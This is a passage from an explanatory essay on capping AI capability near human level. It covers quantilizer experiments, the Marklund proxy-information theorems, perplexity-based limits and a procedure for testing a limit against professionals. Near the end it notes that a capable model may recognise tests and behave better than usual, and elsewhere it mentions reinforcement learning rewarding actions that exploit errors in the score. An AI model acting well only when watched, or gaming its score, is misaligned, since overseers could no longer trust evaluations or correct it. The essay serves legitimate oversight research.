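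The shortage of recordings probably mattered too. Keeping the top 1% leaves 38 runs of Hopper, nine of Mountain Car and four games of pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. Carey points out that the guarantees apply to a perfect quantilizer with access to the whole human distribution, whereas these agents had only a sample of it and copied that imperfectly.

The experiments are better evidence about usefulness than about staying near human level. Each quantilizer learned by copying human play, so it was unlikely to play much better than humans anyway. A harder test would restrict a system that could easily outperform people without the restriction. Later tests by Laidlaw and colleagues come closer, since reinforcement learning agents with a χ² penalty beat their reference policy in all five tasks. But Laidlaw and colleagues measured performance only against that policy,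 not against a range of people.

### Results that people are unlikely to reach

For a task like stacking blocks, 99th-percentile human performance is enough. Critics argue that quantilizers are much less useful for curing cancer or supervising the training of a superhuman AI. Those tasks require results that people hardly ever achieve, and a rule that allows only likely behaviour makes such results harder to reach.

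A quantilizer's cap on the density ratio applies to good plans as well as bad ones. If a human research plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a cure, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.001 raises that chance to at most one in a million. Reducing *q* further would raise the limits on success and disaster by the same factor.

It would also be expensive. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn estimates that a quantilizer needs about 1/*q* samples to gain log(1/*q*) bits of selection. Each extra bit therefore doubles the cost. If scores follow a bell curve, the costs and gains are as follows:

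| *q* | Samples per plan | Bits of selection | Average score, in standard deviations above the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.37 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 20 | 4.95 |

Going from a thousand samples to a million raises the average score less than the first ten samples did. Jermyn concludes that a developer would probably get more ability for the same money by training a bigger model for longer.

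One reader replied to Jermyn's complaint that added power brings added danger. The reader argued that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that doesn't imitate people at all, in cases where the human data are safe and the task needs only mild selection. The same reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the developer generates the thousand samples during training and not for every request. Carey's quantilizers worked much like this. But the second model is only an approximation, so it may give some plans a higher density ratio than 1/*q*.

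Running a quantilizer fast and in many copies makes it hard to keep at human level, but also helps to answer the critics. Most research consists of steps that a good scientist might take, such as running an experiment or checking a calculation. A laboratory with a hundred thousand very good researchers would probably make discoveries that none of them would make alone. It would also make rare human mistakes far more often, so the designers would have to accept more total risk.

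The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems in 2026. An AI under a human-level limit would probably still find some of these solutions and miss others, and nobody could tell beforehand which. Suppose mathematicians have made 30,000 serious attempts at such a problem and all have failed. We can then be 95% confident that a human attempt has less than one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, so a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.001 might succeed as often as one time in ten. But the failures are equally consistent with a chance of one in a trillion, in which case the quantilizer would need about a billion attempts.

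A limit on the quality of the answer is also least necessary for proofs. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a wrong one can't get a high score. But the check doesn't cover what the system did while looking for the proof. Designers could let such a system propose any proof and still restrict how it uses other computers. A cancer drug has no such check, and people discover its hidden problems much later.

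### A theorem about limited capability

Marklund and colleagues published their theorem about catastrophe and a second about the benefits of limiting an AI in March 2026. Both theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy, which the designer might write by hand or derive from people's choices. The true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1.

They compare this agent with two others. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless, so its average reward roughly equals the value of the world before anyone deployed an AI, which they call the *contemporary value*, *V*₀.

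The other agent understands the environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues assume that such an agent earns an average reward near zero, far below *V*₀. They set a threshold *V*† between these two values and count any result below it as catastrophic.

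To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\epsilon)\big)$$

Bern(*x*) is a coin toss with probability *x* of heads, and ε is a number slightly above the arbitrary agent's average reward. To find *p*, we take the outcome that is easiest to bring about and ask how likely a capable agent would be to succeed if it tried, averaged over all the environments it might be in.

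The KL term reflects how hard it is to describe one safe outcome when nearly all outcomes are bad. But that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list of about 1/*p* alternatives.

The size of this number depends on the inputs. If *V*† is 0.5 and ε is one in a million, the KL term is about 9 bits. With a *p* of one in a billion, the designer must supply 9 billion bits, or about a gigabyte, which is easy. But for an AI that maintains an energy grid's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Their conclusion that the information is impractical to supply depends on estimates like these.

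The theorem also depends on the assumption that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This is false of human preferences, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes that all have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this wouldn't help much, because a group of similar outcomes is about as hard to reach as any one of them. That is reasonable for narrow groups, but a broad group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" is far easier to reach than any exact sequence of events within it. The theorem is therefore less worrying if an AI can learn such broad groups.

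The result about limited capability uses an agent that chooses a distribution *P* over policies to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}] - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

*P*₀ spreads probability evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. A larger λ means stronger optimisation, the opposite of its effect when it multiplies the KL penalty. Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher average true reward than *V*₀, however little information the designer can supply. This requires only that the policies in *P*₀ might differ in how well they really work. They call the result *Goldilocks' Law* because the agent must be neither too weak nor too strong.

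We can see why by starting with a λ of zero, where the agent gets exactly *V*₀. A small increase in λ moves probability towards policies with a higher proxy reward. The true reward then rises as long as the two rewards are positively correlated among those policies, which is possible even with a crude proxy. The five trading options follow the same pattern with the human distribution as *P*₀. Their average true utility is 0.31 when λ is 0, 0.66 when λ is 5 and 0.14 when λ is 50.

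The theorem supports the general idea of limiting an AI, but it doesn't specify which λ to use, and the improvement over *V*₀ could be tiny. *V*₀ is also the value of an AI that does nothing useful, so an agent can exceed it and still be far below human level.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance when more optimisation will turn harmful. It also points out that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective, because the model is finite, the data are a sample and the training stops early. A system that learns a limit through training must also follow that limit imperfectly, so a developer who trains a model to act like the top tenth of professionals has to measure what it actually does.

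Marklund and colleagues also suggest continuing to update the proxy while the agent works. The designer can give feedback, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Their proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. It also doesn't cover today's typical AI product, which stops learning before people use it and may not be maximising anything.

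### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence itself becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, quotes the essay's two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits.

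A limit needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed one eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure, *perplexity*, reflects how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before they train the model further with rewards. They usually report its logarithm, called the *loss*. If the logarithm is natural, a loss of *L* means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about e⁻ᴸ. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

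| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which gives a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning as an example of a suitable milestone. The passage bases the limits on perplexity "and other measurements" but doesn't give a number for the first limit.

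Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that improves as models become more capable in general, so developers don't have to guess which abilities to test. It also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

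Loss can't be used to compare a model with humans directly, though, because people don't work by assigning probabilities to tokens. Developers can't tell from the loss alone whether a model matches a good engineer, so they have to test each model on real tasks. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

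A limit on perplexity could even work against a quantilizer. Lower perplexity means better predictions of what people write, and a quantilizer needs an accurate model of what people do. A developer who stops training while the loss is still high gets a weaker AI, but also a less accurate reference distribution.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but he listed drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The main one is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures show nearly the same loss, about 0.904, for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. A limit on loss would therefore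 have treated them as equals, though they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

Kaplan also warns that if developers agree to limit only pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. This concern fits the theory behind quantilizers, because pretraining mostly teaches a model to imitate, while reinforcement learning pushes it towards whatever scores highest, including actions that score well only because of errors in the score.

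Other evidence suggests that the gap is large. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, so nearly all of the progress between them came from later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If this result holds elsewhere, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a limit left later training as the only way to improve.

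Companies' numbers are also hard to compare. Kaplan points out that each company measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 150 on it. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. That difference is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematics. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the different token counts, and outside evaluators could test every company's models on the same unpublished text. Neither change would make perplexity reflect what a model learns later.

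### A test for a particular limit

Designers can learn more by comparing the restricted system with professionals on the job it will do. The professionals should have the same information, tools and instructions as the system, and the designers should record how long they take. The designers should also decide whether the professionals may use AI assistants. If they may, "human level" will rise whenever the assistants improve, and so will a limit tied to it. Using a fixed set of results from people working without AI avoids this.

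Suppose 20 professionals each complete the same 100 tasks, and a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of whole plans completes each task once. For every task, expert judges rank the 21 results without knowing who produced them. A system that only imitates the professionals should come first in about 5 of the 100 tasks. A quantilizer that works as intended should come first in about 42, if its score ranks results as the judges do. The second figure is based on the chance that a result drawn at random from the top tenth of human results beats 20 random human results.

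If the system comes first 70 times, the limit is too loose, because the system is doing better than the top tenth of professionals would. The designers may have applied the cutoff at every step, or another program may be choosing among several copies' answers. If the result is near 5, either the limit is too tight or the score doesn't track quality. The designers can find out which by reducing *q* in a sandbox, where the system's actions can't affect anyone. If the judges' ratings improve and harm doesn't increase, the limit was too tight. If the score rises but the ratings don't, the score doesn't track quality, and loosening the limit would make matters worse.

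The judges need testing as well. The designers can plant serious errors in some of the results, including the best ones, and count how many the judges find. If the judges miss many, the system's work is already too difficult for them to assess, and the limit is too loose for that task regardless of the rankings.

The designers should measure harm separately, because excellent work can have bad side effects. They should follow up a sample of tasks finished by people and by the system, and compare the rates of serious harm. With a *q* of 0.1, a rate more than ten times the human one means that the system isn't a proper quantilizer or that its reference distribution is wrong. A lower rate may still be unacceptable. No test of this size is informative about the rarest disasters, since establishing even the human rate takes tens of thousands of records.

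Total harm also grows with the number of tasks, so a system can do too much damage even if every result passes the comparison with human work. Designers can prevent this by deciding how many serious mistakes a year they can accept and calculating the maximum number of tasks from that.

A capable model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls. The designers should therefore hide test tasks among ordinary work and keep sampling after release. They should repeat the comparison whenever they change the model, give it new tools or run more copies. If the system keeps passing but completes too few tasks to justify its cost, they can loosen the limit in small steps and run the same test after each one.
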